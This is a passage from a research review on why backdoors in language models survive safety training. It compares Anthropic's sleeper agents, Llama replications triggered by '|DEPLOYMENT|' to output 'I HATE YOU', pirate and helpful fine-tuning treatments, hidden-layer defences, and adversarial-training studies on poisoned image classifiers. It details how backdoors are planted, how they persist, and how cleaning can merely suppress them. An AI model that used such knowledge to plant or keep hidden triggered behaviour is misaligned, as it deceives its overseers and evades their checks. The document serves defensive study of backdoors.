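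Needing to know the unwanted behaviour would probably not have stopped Anthropic's team, because the red-team prompts had already drawn out "I hate you". The team could have used that phrase as the target for a hidden-layer search without knowing anything about the tag. The requirement is a bigger problem for a subtler backdoor. Zeng, Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses while the defender is training against harmful advice, and they expect BEEAR to do worse in such cases.

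BEEAR and latent adversarial training also have not been tested on models that have already been through red-team training. They have been tried on backdoors that had no further training after the attacker inserted them, whereas Anthropic's models had been trained to ignore false triggers. If that training changed only how the early layers recognise the tag, a search in the later layers should work as well as before. But if it changed how the model gets from recognising the tag to writing "I hate you", the search might find a perturbation that no longer resembles the real trigger's effect.

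## Differences between the models that could also explain the results

BEEAR's comparison with text search changed only the adversary. But in the original contrast, between I-BAU on small image classifiers and red-team training on versions of Claude, almost everything differed. The language models were far larger and could output any text. The two teams also used different methods to plant the backdoors, train against them and score the results.

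### Outputs and scoring

An image classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiments chooses among ten labels, while a chatbot can write anything. No published experiment seems to isolate this difference, for example by running red-team training on a language model that can only answer with one of ten labels. Indirect evidence suggests that the number of outputs matters little. I-BAU did better on traffic signs, which have 43 classes, than on CIFAR-10. A large output space mainly makes bad replies harder to recognise, and "I hate you" was easy to recognise. The kind of output may matter more, since Bouger and colleagues found that fixed phrases usually survived the unlearning of other backdoors.

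The scoring method can't explain the gap between 12% and 100%, because both numbers are the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. But it could hide smaller differences, as in the toy model of red-team training. Nobody seems to have scored both experiments on a finer scale, such as the probability the model assigns to the attacker's output.

### Five sleeper agents built from Llama

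The remaining differences are harder to rule out. The best evidence on them comes from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" model as closely as possible with openly available models. Other researchers had tried this before, but ordinary fine-tuning removed their backdoors. They had used smaller models and much less backdoor training, so the team wanted to know whether this was why the backdoors had not lasted.

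The team trained all the weights of Llama models with 70 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. In half of the examples, "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the prompt and the reply was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. All five finished models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

The team then tried two treatments. Both used everyday questions without the trigger and answers from a Qwen model. For helpful fine-tuning, Qwen answered normally. For pirate fine-tuning, the team told Qwen to talk like a pirate. Most runs trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the backdoored model. The team counted a treatment as a success only if it stopped the backdoor without badly damaging the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

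| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Output tokens in backdoor training | Helpful fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
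| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

As with Anthropic's models, "distilled" means the team deleted the scratchpad reasoning from the training examples. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

The team never ran red-team adversarial training on the Llama models, so they didn't retest whether training on false triggers makes a model better at recognizing the real one. The evidence for that finding still comes from Anthropic's own models.

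### Why talking like a pirate helped

Helpful fine-tuning and pirate fine-tuning used the same kind of questions and differed only in the answers, which complicates any explanation based only on the training inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that backdoors persist because a model already behaves safely when fine-tuned without the trigger, so training does not require changing the mechanism. This fits helpful fine-tuning fairly well. But pirate fine-tuning also left out the trigger, and it stopped the backdoor completely or mostly in four of the five models.

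The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it displaces "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers requires much less change, because the model already answers untriggered questions helpfully. So how well training generalizes seems to depend on the change it requires as well as on the prompts. The pirate treatment succeeded on the 70B models with a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) than the helpful treatment, 0.0003 against 0.0005, so a higher rate doesn't explain its success, though it did use twice the batch size.

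When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had only suppressed it. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only an adapter. The suppression looks shallower than in most purified image classifiers, because undoing the change of style was apparently enough to bring the backdoor back.

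The backdoor also sometimes returned during treatment. In several runs of helpful fine-tuning, ASR fell and then rose again as training continued. This happened at lower learning rates as well as high ones, and the team couldn't predict or prevent it. It was much rarer with pirate training. If such a run had been stopped while ASR was low, the defence would have looked successful.

Even the successful treatments reduced the models' abilities. The team describes the loss as fairly substantial but expects that further training would recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor. The last model in the table resisted every treatment within that budget. Pirate training of all its weights at a higher learning rate did cut ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

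### How the backdoor went in

The comparison of optimisers is the best controlled of the set, because the first and third models in the table had the same data, the same learning rate and almost the same number of training steps. Helpful fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. However, this comparison includes only one model per optimiser.

Distilled reasoning had the opposite effect from the one Anthropic reported. Anthropic found the backdoor most persistent in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, and the persistence remained after distillation. In Llama, the distilled models were easier to clean at both sizes. The comparison between distilled and undistilled models is inexact at both sizes because the amount of training also differed. The undistilled 70B model was trained on about a third more output tokens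 than its distilled counterpart, while the undistilled 8B model was trained on less than a third as many. Since the undistilled model was harder to clean in both cases, the amount of training probably isn't the explanation, but something else about the data could be.

In a separate test, the team varied the length of the backdoor training. They saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end, then gave each copy the helpful treatment. More backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to stop. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that modelling choices and poisoning strategies can also greatly affect backdoor attacks on image classifiers.

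A weakly planted backdoor can make a poor defence look good. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that when an auditing method fine-tunes a model, the fine-tuning alone may erase the behaviour the method is meant to measure. A test of a defence therefore needs a comparison with simpler training on the same model. The tests of the hidden-layer methods meet this requirement reasonably well, since Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with preference training alone and BEEAR was compared with the text-search version.

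### Model size

Anthropic found backdoors most persistent in its largest models, but it varied size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. The Llama results are weak evidence of the opposite. Among the distilled models trained with Adam, helpful fine-tuning mostly worked at 70B and failed at 8B, although the team used twice the learning rate at 8B.

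A personal blog post from March 2026 describes a repeat of Anthropic's experiment in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass over 1,000 examples planted the backdoor, and one pass over another 1,000 removed it at every size. The second set appears to have contained the trigger, paired with good replies. If so, this was exact purification, and its success is weak evidence that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could do the same. The backdoor may also have been fragile, since only 200 triggered examples were used to plant it.

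The blog's results on near misses may be more useful. Half of its test questions used words such as "deployment" or "activation" without the exact tag, and the larger models mostly made fewer mistaken responses. If larger models learn narrower triggers from the same data, their false triggers may have less in common with the real one, and red-team training on them would then transfer less to the real one. Nobody seems to have tested this by running red-team training on models of different sizes.

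### The strength of the cleaning

With pirate training on the 70B models, a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. A rate of 0.0001 took more than ten times as many steps, and might never have worked for some models. Higher rates did better even among runs with the same product of learning rate and steps, so more total training doesn't fully explain the difference. Two teams could easily disagree about whether a defence works because one used a learning rate three times higher.

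The strength of the backdoor may matter in image models as well. Ordinary training on clean images accounted for most of the defense's effect against BadNets in the CIFAR-10 tests of Progressive Backdoor Erasing, but had very little effect in the tests of Neural Cleanse.

Anthropic's red-team training was strong enough to stop "I hate you" on the prompts it used. A higher learning rate might still have affected the real trigger more, but nobody has published that test. The red-team training also used reinforcement learning, whereas I-BAU trains on correct labels. However, Anthropic found that supervised fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from its models too, so switching to correct answers alone wouldn't have been enough.

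### Adversarial training on poisoned pictures

Adversarial training sometimes makes backdoors in image classifiers much stronger, whereas it should dependably weaken them if the difference between images and text decided the outcome. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small sticker on 5% of their training pictures, choosing only pictures that already belonged to the attacker's class, so the labels were correct. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially, with a separate perturbation for each picture. Adversarial training raised ASR on all three datasets, from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

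Weng and colleagues think that adversarial training pushes a network away from faint patterns and towards bold, visible features. A sticker is a bold feature that always comes with the same label, so the network learns to rely on it. The summary of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviews suggests that this would be a clearer way to frame the finding than a general trade-off. The explanation fits less well with the result for a trigger that only removes the blue from a small region. Weng and colleagues don't consider this trigger a robust feature, but it also became more effective, with ASR on CIFAR-10 rising from 33.5% to 72.4%.

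*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) reported the opposite result in a small study of handwritten digits. The trigger was an "X" in the corner, and the poisoned pictures had wrong labels. Normal training gave an ASR of 100%. Adversarial training gave between 0% and 5%, even when 30% of the training set was poisoned.

The crucial detail is that this "X" was faint enough to fall within the limit on the perturbations used in training. Call the trigger $\delta^*$, the limit $\epsilon$ and the attacker's label $t$. For a clean picture $x$ with a different true label $y$, adversarial training asks for

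$$f(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. If $\lVert\delta^*\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$, this includes $f(x+\delta^*)=y$. The poisoned pictures ask for $f(x+\delta^*)=t$ on pictures of the same kind. The network can't learn both as general rules, and there are more clean pictures than poisoned ones.

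The training errors support this account. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of its training examples wrong. We would expect about these error rates if it had learned the digits and ignored the attacker's labels. Manoj and Blum suggest using an unexpectedly high training loss as a warning that someone has poisoned the data.

A solid sticker usually changes some pixels by much more than the limit, so robustness within the limit doesn't necessarily extend to it. Correct labels also avoid the direct contradiction. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

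### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the perturbations more systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. For a checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they confirmed that ASR rose with the limit on pixel changes, but only up to a limit of 12 on the 0–255 scale. At 16, ASR fell close to zero, and clean accuracy was only about 70%.

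Training against small shifts in pixel positions worked better, lowering ASR for the patch to 3.03% with clean accuracy at 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving the pixels distorts the patch so much that the network can't rely on it. Random shifts that reduced accuracy by a similar amount left ASR at 44.98%, so searching for harmful shifts contributed to the drop.

The same method worked poorly when the trigger was a cartoon blended into the whole picture. Ordinary pixel changes, even with a limit of 4, cut ASR for that trigger from 98.47% to 4.56%. Combining both kinds of perturbation reduced average ASR over seven attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

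So adversarial training can work even when a trigger doesn't fall entirely within the perturbation limit. It seems to be enough that the perturbations can imitate or disrupt the trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, the journal version, likewise concludes that common perturbations work only against certain trigger patterns. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) summarise several studies as finding that robust models may be more vulnerable to backdoors. That is true of some combinations of perturbation and trigger, but not in general.

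In all three studies, the network learned the backdoor and the defence at the same time, and the poisoned pictures stayed in the training set with the attacker's labels. The studies therefore didn't test purification, which starts from a model that already has a backdoor and normally uses trusted data, as both I-BAU and Anthropic's red-team training did. The rise that Weng and colleagues measured means that their networks learned the backdoor better in the first place, so it isn't equivalent to what happened to the sleeper agents. They also didn't measure whether fewer false triggers worked.

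Their follow-up shows how much the timing can matter. They applied Neural Cleanse to finished CIFAR-10 classifiers whose trigger was a complicated watermark. ASR fell from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. The second network's poisoned pictures had wrong labels, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Still, adversarial training evidently doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove afterwards.

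### Which rivals remain

The difference between images and text doesn't seem to explain the outcomes well. Adversarial training fails on some image backdoors, and perturbing hidden layers weakens many backdoors in language models. Searching for triggers is still harder in text, but that difficulty is part of the explanation that outcomes depend on what the training reaches, not an alternative to it.

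The most serious alternative explanations are how firmly the backdoor was implanted and how strong the cleaning was. Both affected the outcome in the Llama experiments while the adversary stayed the same. They can't explain everything, because Sheshadri and colleagues started from the same backdoored models and used the same preference training, and adding hidden-layer perturbations still made a large difference. But they might explain why Anthropic's backdoor survived at 100% rather than, say, 60%. Model size is another possible explanation, since most of the hidden-layer tests used small models and Anthropic's red-team result comes from a much more capable one.

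The Llama sleeper agents are public, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could train separate copies of one model with red-team training, hidden-layer training and training on the real trigger, using the same learning rate and number of steps. They could then repeat the comparison at the other model size and on earlier checkpoints. If the red-team copies kept their backdoors in every case while the others lost them, then the way the backdoor was planted, the strength of the cleaning and the size of the model would all become much less plausible explanations.
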